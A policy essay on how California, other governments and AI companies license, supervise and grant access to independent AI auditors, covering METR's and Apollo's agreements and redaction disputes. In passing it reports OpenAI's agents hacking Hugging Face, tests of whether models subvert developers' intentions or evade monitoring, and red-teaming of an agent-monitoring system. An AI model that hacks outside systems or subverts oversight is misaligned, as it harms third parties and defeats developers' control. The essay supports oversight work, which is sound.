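The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. Someone who checks whether a company followed the safety framework California requires it to publish would probably have to register. A group invited by a company to study whether its model speeds up AI research might not have to, if no state law requires the controls under review. Some of the most important work on catastrophic risk could therefore fall outside the register.

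An applicant supplies its contact details, its certifications, the laws under which it audits, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain any claims about how accurate its methods are. The scheme is closer to a register of businesses than to a medical licence, because the law does not require the agency to test applicants' competence, and the agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement.

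Registered auditors must follow four main rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest by itself.
- They may not evaluate their own work, such as a control they designed for the company.
- An individual may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit.
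- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

The 12-month bar applies only to the individual, so the rest of the organisation can continue, and it does not automatically exclude a former employee who worked on something else. The final law also dropped an earlier ban on taking a job with the company within 12 months after an audit, so an auditor can start negotiating a job there as soon as the audit ends. The hope of such a job could soften a verdict even if nobody discusses it during the audit, so lawmakers should restore the ban, at least for the people who lead audits.

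Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least 10 years. They must also follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against, so this rule will have little effect unless the agency uses its power to adopt further professional standards by regulation.

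The law treats licensed accountants separately. They count as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This spares accounting firms a second set of similar rules, but it means two auditors who make the same mistake about a model could answer to different bodies, one of which specialises in accountancy.

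Enforcement is the weakest part of the law. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, and a violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. The auditor first gets written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. But the law doesn't require the agency to inspect auditors routinely. A company that received a lenient verdict has no reason to complain, and outsiders may never see the audit report, which the law requires auditors to give only to the company. Unless the agency adds inspections, it will depend on insiders to report bad audits.

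Cost may limit what the scheme adds. The agency estimated that running an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025). The law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of administering it. If, for example, 40 auditors registered and split the whole estimated cost equally, each would pay $125,000 to $250,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small nonprofit might have to leave the market. Basing fees on revenue or paying part of the cost from taxes would avoid that.

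### California's designated auditors

SB 813, signed the same day, creates a higher, voluntary tier. An auditor can ask the same agency to designate it an independent verification organization (IVO) in recognition of its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes. In writing its criteria, the agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and remain free from control by the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the results. This rule forbids a bonus for a favourable verdict but does not stop the company from hiring a different IVO the next year.

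The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It has to consider six problems:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that calls the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
- lapses in cybersecurity

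These grounds are sensible, but the agency needs a way to discover the problems. An IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. As with the register, the law does not require anyone to inspect the underlying audits. The agency could learn about a new donor from the annual report, but probably not that an auditor ignored a failed test.

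The law also requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Engineers know which tests are practical, and rivals may expose each other's self-serving proposals. But all the companies benefit from standards that are easy to pass, so the agency should publish each group's members and proposals and not let the companies make the final decision.

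SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency may accept an audit done for another regime with substantially similar requirements, which saves money but could carry over that regime's weaknesses. According to Mondaq, this means someone must check the earlier audit for gaps before relying on it.

The proposed supervisor changed as the bill moved through the Legislature. Early drafts had the Attorney General designate private organisations for renewable three-year periods. Later versions gave the work to a new standards and safety commission. The final law gives it to an existing agency, which avoids the delay of creating a commission but loses the separation a commission could have provided. The bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and no senator voted against the final version.

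### The executive order and the November proposals

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and complete key work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, so auditors may be able to register for about a year before they have to.

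The order also asked for advice on stronger laws. Random Lengths News reported that the options included placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies and verifying companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments to standards that an IVO considers adequate. In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

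The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would make the voluntary second tier compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked sufficient independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Unredacted findings would let officials compare what auditors tell them with what auditors tell the public. Officials still could not see evidence an auditor overlooked through this access alone, so an eventual bill should also include a power to inspect.

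| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does about auditors |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Law | Makes registration compulsory for covered audits from 1 January 2029 |
| SB 813 | Law | Creates a voluntary designation for expert auditors |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force; directs state agencies | Brings forward the criteria for IVOs and the register to 2027 |
| November recommendations | Proposal; needs legislation | Would require independent testing by licensed IVOs and let the state revoke licences |

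### Illinois, Congress and the European Union

Illinois SB 315 requires companies to be audited, which California's two laws do not, but this requirement does not settle who supervises the auditor. If a law requires an "independent" auditor but gives nobody the job of approving or inspecting one, the company first decides who qualifies. A prosecutor or court might question that decision only after something has gone wrong. Illinois's audit requirement and California's register could complement each other, because compulsory audits create demand for auditors and a register gives someone authority over them.

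The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote on it in September, and that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, also supports it. Until it passes, the bill gives no federal body power over auditors. Its sponsors should specify whether a state licence would satisfy the federal requirement and who could bar an auditor from federal work. Otherwise, an auditor whose licence California had revoked might keep working under federal law.

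In one of the European Union's two separate arrangements, private organisations called notified bodies check certain high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, such as some used in regulated products, before companies sell them. National authorities designate and monitor these bodies and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, provides a second level of supervision and can investigate if it doubts a body's competence. This full licensing system does not cover general-purpose models as such.

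The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of those models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of a scientific panel that it selects. The panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangers. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice may choose their own outside evaluators, subject to conditions on qualifications and independence. The AI Office can question the evidence these evaluators produce, but it does not license them the way national authorities license notified bodies. The EU's powers to discipline a private evaluator who cleared a frontier model are therefore much weaker than its strong powers to examine the model itself.

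Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Matt O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework would be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. In the meantime, national supervisors could at least tell each other when they suspend an auditor, so that it cannot simply move its business to another country.

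### The accounting board as a model

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The PCAOB has all four powers: it registers accounting firms before they can audit companies listed in the United States, sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines them.

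The board is a private nonprofit corporation. The SEC appoints its five members after consulting the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary. Members serve staggered five-year terms, and exactly two of them must be or have been certified public accountants. This gives the board accounting expertise without letting accountants form a majority. The SEC also approves the board's standards and annual budget, and can review its penalties.

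Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee that listed companies pay according to their market value. Brokers and dealers also contribute. A company cannot reduce the fee by hiring a friendlier auditor, and the board does not need to please accounting firms to stay solvent. The board's 2025 budget was about $400 million. A body supervising a handful of AI auditors would need far less, but the same kind of fee could fund it.

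The board has had serious leaks of its confidential inspection plans. In 2018 federal prosecutors and the SEC brought cases over the leaks against former board employees and partners at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. Some of the employees had left the board for KPMG. The firm could use the leaked plans to improve the files for audits it knew inspectors would examine. KPMG later paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and other misconduct. A body that supervises AI auditors should therefore limit its inspectors' freedom to take jobs with the auditors they inspect, and tell as few people as possible which audits it will check.

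Politics has also affected who sits on the board. The SEC replaced all the board's members in 2017 and 2018, removed its chair in 2021 after a new administration took office, and sought another chair's resignation in 2025. Supporters of such changes can argue that elected governments should be able to correct a weak supervisor, but repeated changes make a strict standard look temporary to auditors and companies.

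In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have gone further, abolishing the board and moving its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that the provision did not qualify for the fast-track budget process, and the final law left it out. Merging the two bodies might have cut some duplicated administration, and would also have put the auditors' supervisor inside the agency that enforces the law against their clients.

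Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors", which would do a job for AI similar to the accounting board's. The accounting board is a good model for compulsory registration, routine inspection and funding by levy. It doesn't show how to supply the technical standards that AI auditors lack, because even in finance the board does not write the accounting rules that auditors apply. An AI board that opened before anyone wrote better criteria could still check that auditors were independent, kept records and did the tests they reported. It would find it harder to discipline an auditor for calling a risk "low" when other experts would have called it "moderate".

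### The argument over licensed private auditors

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system they called regulatory markets. A government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a related plan in which companies volunteer to be checked by an independent verification organization (IVO) and receive some protection from liability in return.

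Supporters of these plans point out that governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and that a test written into law may be obsolete before it takes effect. Private organisations can pay more and change their methods within weeks. Freedman also hopes they could keep technical findings separate from political decisions about what the government should force companies to do.

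Some of these supporters have an interest in the outcome. Clark's company would be audited. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) lists Fathom as the source of SB 813, and Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the November recommendations, according to Random Lengths News. Their arguments may still be right, but California should also seek advice from people who did not help develop the idea.

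Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks the plan would fail. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he argues that auditors would do the minimum the government required and compete for clients on speed and price. He points out that government approval did not make credit rating agencies strict before the 2008 crisis, because the penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas strictness would have lost them business immediately.

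Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict auditors. Someone buying a building wants it to be fireproof because they would suffer in a fire. But a business buying an AI system may prefer more features to more safety, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Governments, too, hesitate to destroy a large auditor. He cites the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who faced a fine of only $745,000.

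Supporters can answer that the government would revoke the licence of a private regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes. This threat is weaker for catastrophic risks, because catastrophes can be rare even under a bad auditor. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year under a good auditor and a 3% chance under a bad one. After five years, the good auditor would have a clean record 95% of the time and the bad one 86% of the time. A government that waited for catastrophes would usually be unable to tell the two apart, so it has to judge auditors on evidence that arrives sooner, such as errors found when someone repeats their work.

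Public assignment would remove the pressure to please clients. Scholl objects that random assignment would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve auditing, but auditors could still compete for a place on the list and for a larger share of the work, which would go to those who prove more accurate in repeat checks. The reformed scheme in Gujarat combined random assignment with extra pay for accuracy, though repeat checks suit measurements better than judgements.

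Scholl is also right to doubt that private auditors can keep facts out of politics. As he notes, evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of political disputes. An auditor can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous task, but someone must still decide what rate is acceptable. Elected officials should make that decision openly. If they leave it to an auditor by asking for a verdict of "acceptably safe", they also give companies a reason to look for an auditor who tolerates more risk.

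The laws California passed differ from the plan Scholl criticises. Early drafts of SB 813 gave a developer with a certified model a defence against lawsuits, but legislators later weakened that defence and then removed it. A court may now treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. This makes a weak audit less likely to protect a developer in court, but it also leaves developers with little reason to volunteer for a strict one. The November proposals would solve that by making independent testing compulsory. But if companies could still choose among licensed IVOs, most of Scholl's criticism would apply to those proposals too.

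### Who oversees the overseer?

A supervisory body can become lazy, partisan or too friendly with the people it supervises. It is better to give several institutions limited powers over the body than to add another supervisor above it, because the new supervisor could develop the same faults. With several institutions, a company or politician would have to influence more than one of them.

Dividing the appointments prevents one official from filling the body with allies. For example, a governor could appoint two of five members, each house of the legislature one, and a panel of scientists the fifth. At most two members should have worked for an AI company or an auditor within the past five years. The appointers can still deadlock, or agree to accept each other's weak candidates. One political party may also control the governorship and both houses, as in California. The law should let members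 stay until their successors take office, so that no appointer can disable the body by leaving seats empty.

Fixed, staggered terms prevent a new government from replacing every member immediately, but only if the law also limits dismissal. The accounting board's members had five-year terms and strong protection against removal, but in 2010 the Supreme Court found part of that protection unconstitutional in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. The SEC could then remove them at will. A federal AI board would face the same constraint, while a state's freedom to protect its officials depends largely on its own constitution. Strong protection also makes it harder to remove an incompetent member.

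Publishing inspection results lets outsiders judge both the auditor and the supervisor. If inspectors report serious faults in the same auditor three years running and the supervisor never acts, journalists and legislators can ask why. The accounting board publishes much of what its inspectors find, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This encourages repairs but leaves investors uninformed in the meantime. A supervisor of AI auditors will have to withhold some details about weapons and security, so it should at least publish the number and severity of faults for each auditor, although these figures will leave out any faults its inspectors missed.

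Courts can stop a supervisor from acting beyond its powers or striking off an auditor without a fair hearing. But the people most likely to sue are auditors who lost a licence or companies that dislike a decision. A member of the public who thinks the body licensed a bad auditor will often struggle to show a personal harm that would allow a court to hear the case. Litigation therefore tends to burden a strict supervisor more than a lax one. A legislature could partly correct this by letting members of the public demand a written answer when the body declines to investigate a complaint. AB 1405 provides only that California's agency "may" investigate.

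Legislators can oversee the agency by holding hearings, changing the law and cutting its budget. SB 813 requires IVOs to report to the Legislature each year, but those reports contain little about how well the agency supervises auditors. The agency should also have to report how many auditors it inspected, what it found and how long it took to act. Legislators have little time for such reports in quiet years, and companies can lobby legislators as well as the agency. California could ask its State Auditor, which already examines state agencies, to reopen a random sample of licensing decisions every two or three years. It would have to hire outside experts for the technical questions, with no ties to the auditors whose licences they reviewed.

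## Agreeing on access, independence and publication

A licence allows an auditor to take on clients, but it does not give them the right to access a company's systems or publish what they find. Unless a law grants those rights, the auditor and the company must negotiate them in a contract, and the company has more bargaining power because it controls the access.

The contract should cover the scope of the audit, the systems and records the auditor may see, private interviews with staff, conflicts of interest, the time allowed, publication, redaction, and how either side can end the agreement.

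### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

The arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 gives METR more access than Anthropic gives any other evaluator. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the six METR employees get roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. These conversations are useful because auditors often learn from them which records to ask for.

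Anthropic keeps three things off limits, Reuters reported: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, meaning the internal design of its models. Each exclusion has an ordinary justification, but each could also hide something an auditor needs:

- Customers expect privacy, but an auditor who wants to know whether safeguards stop misuse may need to see how people actually misuse the model. Anonymised samples would usually be enough.
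- Companies need confidential legal advice. However, a company could send an incident report through its lawyers and then call it privileged, so the contract should state that the underlying facts and logs stay open to the auditor.
- Anthropic fears that details of its architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

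The exclusion of architecture deserves the most attention because technical details can change a verdict. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, used private information about how the model's scale and training differed from its predecessor's. Partly because of this information, METR doubted that the older model's good behaviour was much evidence of how the new one would behave. An auditor without it might have accepted the comparison.

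METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may object publicly to redactions but may not reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR has gained these rights gradually since the early pilots described in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. In March 2026 Anthropic could still veto METR's whole review of the Opus 4.6 report. By October Anthropic had given up that power over METR, though not over every evaluator.

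Some security specialists doubt that six people are enough. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and inevitably leave some unread. He is right if METR tries to judge the entire company, but a small team can answer a narrow question well. METR's *Updates* (2026) reports that one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

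### The negotiations over publication

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently changed by 8 October, a week before the METR announcement.

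Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters' sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot establish exactly who asked for what, but Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted a veto in some cases.

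A company can also control much of what an evaluator publishes without having a veto. Reuters saw an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract defines "confidential" as everything the evaluator learns on the company's premises, the evaluator can publish almost nothing of substance. The parties therefore need to negotiate the definition as carefully as the right to publish.

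### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

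SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

A new evaluator can reasonably be given less access until it has shown that it can protect secrets, but that does not justify a veto over what it publishes. An evaluator in the first tier sees the least, so it has the fewest secrets to reveal, and Anthropic could protect those with the same narrow redactions it uses in the other tiers. The veto also conflicts with Anthropic's own requirements for outside evaluators, which Clubic lists as expertise, real independence, deep access and freedom to publish.

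Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. That gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic while it writes the review, even if nobody at Anthropic intends this. Anthropic could remove the incentive by publishing the conditions for both now and limiting them to matters such as security and factual accuracy. Better still, someone who has not read the review's verdict could decide whether to grant SecureBio the additional access and rights.

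### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups will first examine whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, and how well OpenAI's safeguards work. OpenAI will share source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved versions of models from different stages of training, and conversations with its researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs" (quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

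Zvi praises the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Evaluators with that access can come across worrying documents by searching, while those given only what the evaluation needs can't request documents they don't know exist.

Apollo's terms are the most specific. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Setting these claims in advance makes it harder for either side to narrow the question after seeing the results.

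OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. "Confidential information" could cover much more than Anthropic's fixed categories, so how much OpenAI can ask to redact depends largely on how it uses the term.

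Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the outage. If the logs are missing and OpenAI will not confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it works badly where the company kept poor records, and poor records are themselves a warning sign.

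### What evaluators have asked for

In their public letter in September, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed it. METR made more detailed proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. According to Reuters, METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms covers the redactions but mentions neither private interviews nor a deadline for publication.

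The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The standard's three subjects cover most of what the parties later argued over: whether the company can influence the evaluator, what the evaluator can examine, and what readers learn about how the evaluator reached the result.

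A shared standard helps small evaluators bargain with companies. Without one, a company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can look for another evaluator that accepts weaker ones. But a voluntary standard works only if evaluators turn down work that doesn't meet it, or at least state in their reports which conditions the company refused. A supervisory body could make the minimum terms a condition of the auditor's licence, so that no licensed auditor could accept less.

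### Turning the demands into contract terms

The contract should first set the audit's scope by naming the models the auditor will examine, including internal ones, and the claims the auditor will judge. It should state what happens if the company changes a model or safeguard during the audit. The auditor also needs the right to request records the contract doesn't list, with a log of each request and the company's answer. If the published verdict summarizes the refused requests, readers can see which records the auditor could not examine.

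An auditor's deadline should depend on when it gets the evidence. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. Reuters reported that it took six days over three visits, and that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. Under a strict two-day limit, they would have had to report on incomplete data. A contract can prevent this by counting the time only from when the company certifies that it has delivered the agreed records, and by extending the deadline if the auditor finds some missing.

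Staff interviews need to be private. Negotiators discussed preventing leaks by having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, but this would make it easy for managers to learn who said what. A company could reasonably supervise access to a server that holds model weights, but it should not supervise interviews. The auditor can keep a confidential list of interviewees and publish only their number and broad roles.

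Negotiators also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This makes sense for individuals, who can't forget one company's methods while advising its rival, but it would do harm if applied to whole organisations, because an evaluator with only one client depends entirely on that client. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and isolates its Anthropic team from other colleagues. Auditors should also disclose shares, talks about jobs and other paid work before they see confidential material.

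The company should have a fixed period to correct mistakes before publication. Ten working days seems realistic, because METR sent its review of the Opus 4.6 report to Anthropic for publication review on 4 March and published it on 12 March. If the company does not reply in time, the auditor should be free to publish.

Corrections can also become pressure. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but readers cannot judge the effect of a change in emphasis without seeing the earlier draft. The Opus 4.6 review sets a better example. After Anthropic revised its own report, METR dropped two significant objections, six minor ones and one already resolved in private correspondence, and listed them all in an appendix.

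Finally, the contract should set terms for ending it. Reuters' account of the METR arrangement mentions no fixed term or notice period. A company that can end access at any time can stop an investigation before it produces anything to publish, which weakens the auditor's right to publish without approval. That right should survive termination and cover unfinished work. Both sides should have to announce the termination within a few days, and the company should have to preserve the records the auditor was using in case a successor needs them.

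### METR's four tests for a redaction

METR has used the same four tests in two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, which ask whether a model might act against the company's interests in ways that lead to catastrophe:

1. Scope: what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does the auditor agree with the reason the company gives in public?
3. Balance: does the redaction weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in knowing?
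4. Materiality: does the missing information matter to any of the auditor's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its Opus 4.6 report, and METR read all of them. Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four. METR accepted this, although it noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic cited public safety for the fifth, and METR would have added "operational security" as a reason.

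METR judged that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. It also found that the redacted information did not greatly influence its conclusions. All five redactions therefore seem acceptable, though one was probably longer than it needed to be.

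METR reached these judgements while Anthropic had a veto over its review, which is a reason for some caution. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it was never published. Anthropic's check of the text also changed little. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the two models differ, and said none of its major conclusions depended on what it removed.

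The tests apply only to passages that the company wrote and then redacted. Anthropic also gave METR information in private messages that never appeared in the risk report, and METR did not review whether each omission was appropriate. Some of this information was relevant. For example, Anthropic told METR that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, though people then did a basic check of those. A company could avoid awkward redactions by leaving such facts out of its report, so an auditor should apply the tests to all the non-public evidence behind a verdict.

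METR's report on AI agents inside four companies begins with a statement that, except where noted, no company had redacted information important to the report's conclusions. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Every audit should include a statement like METR's about redactions, which takes only one sentence.

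A redaction can pass the first three tests and still fail the fourth. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment are a likely example, even if the commercial reasons for them were good. The auditor should then say that the public version does not support the verdict by itself, and someone else with access should see the full evidence.

### The case for secrecy

AI companies spend billions of dollars on research that a rival could copy from a few pages of notes. A leak could also help a less careful developer catch up, so the harm would not be limited to shareholders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among leading AI companies, therefore calls for assessments only "where appropriate" and says they should be secure as well as rigorous.

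An auditor with access to several companies is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to models that were already public and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. METR requires phishing-resistant logins, limits most services to approved devices and lets researchers see test transcripts only from models they are authorised to work on, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). These are serious precautions, but a well-funded government could still get past them.

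The strongest argument for withholding parts of an audit is that some details are dangerous. If an auditor finds a way to get weapon instructions from a model, publishing the method would help attackers before the company could fix the problem. But the auditor can nearly always publish the conclusion without the method.

Evaluators answer that companies' secrets are often also evidence about risk. How a company trains a model affects both the company's competitive position and the chance that the model learns to deceive. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests that evaluators withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the validity of a test. It does not include commercial harm among those reasons. A voluntary audit can't realistically ignore commercial harm, because companies would share less,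 but commercial harm should carry less weight than a danger to the public.

Evaluators also need to keep some information secret, because a company that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to answer them well without making it safer. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' information especially poorly. Google and AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded, tried a technical solution with Google's Gemini model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how it worked. Both sides first approved the code. AVERI's encrypted questions and the model's weights then went into a protected area of Google's hardware, which kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

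AVERI then gave its results to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The technique solved the problem of leaks, but it left the public with no new information about how safe Gemini is. It also suits a fixed set of questions much better than an investigation that depends on interviews and internal records.

Companies have a better case for keeping secrets from the public than from the auditor. Good security can reduce the risk of showing an auditor a trade secret, but nobody can take back a secret once it is published. Commercial secrets lose value as newer models replace old ones, so a contract could make each commercial redaction expire after, say, 12 months unless the company gives a new reason to keep it. Redactions of weapons-related details should not expire automatically.

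### Who settles a disputed redaction

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Knows what would help a rival or an attacker | Can hide embarrassing evidence |
| The auditor | Knows which evidence the verdict needs | May reveal a secret that nobody can make secret again |
| A cleared third party | Has less to gain from either answer | Takes time, and may lack the expertise |

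Under its arrangement with METR, Anthropic makes the final decision, subject to fixed categories. METR's remedy is to object publicly, which puts some pressure on Anthropic, but a reader who cannot see the missing passage will struggle to tell which of them is right. An auditor may also object less often than it should. METR and Redwood admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report.

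If the auditor decides what to publish, the company cannot suppress a finding, but it will probably show the auditor less to begin with. The auditor might also release a dangerous method, which cannot be undone, whereas a passage the company wrongly removed can be restored later. Auditors should therefore have full control over their conclusions, but not over every detail of the supporting evidence.

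An opinion piece in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when disclosure could cause harm. The public version would still state the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and whether there was any material disagreement. This is the best of the three arrangements for disputes that matter to a verdict. The reviewer would have to be allowed to see the disputed passage and have no financial ties to the company, its rivals or the auditor. Reviewers may lean towards secrecy, because people will blame them for a harmful disclosure but rarely notice an unnecessary redaction. Requiring the company to prove that a redaction is needed would partly correct this.

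A workable procedure could run as follows:

1. Within five working days of receiving the draft, the company marks each passage it wants to remove and gives a specific reason.
2. The auditor agrees or suggests a substitute, such as a range in place of an exact figure.
3. If they still disagree, the auditor publishes the rest on time, marks the gap and states whether the missing passage is material.
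4. The reviewer applies METR's four tests within ten working days and publishes a short decision.
5. If the reviewer keeps a material passage secret, the supervisory body receives the full text.

Most disputes should end at the second step, as the one over METR's Opus 4.6 review did when METR reworded a single point. Companies and auditors can adopt the remaining steps without a new law. They can name a reviewer in the contract, and a replacement in case the first has a conflict of interest, before either side knows which passages it will want to publish or remove.

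## Checking whether the auditor's work is sound

A supervisory body can inspect an AI audit by checking whether the evidence supports the verdict, whether someone else gets the same result, and whether the auditor can find a flaw that the inspectors planted. It usually cannot look up the right answer, because nobody knows for certain, for example, whether a new model would deceive its developer.

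### Reading the auditor's files

Inspectors usually begin with the auditor's file. They check which tests the auditor ran, which awkward results it set aside, and how it reached its conclusion from the evidence. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this every year for the largest accounting firms.

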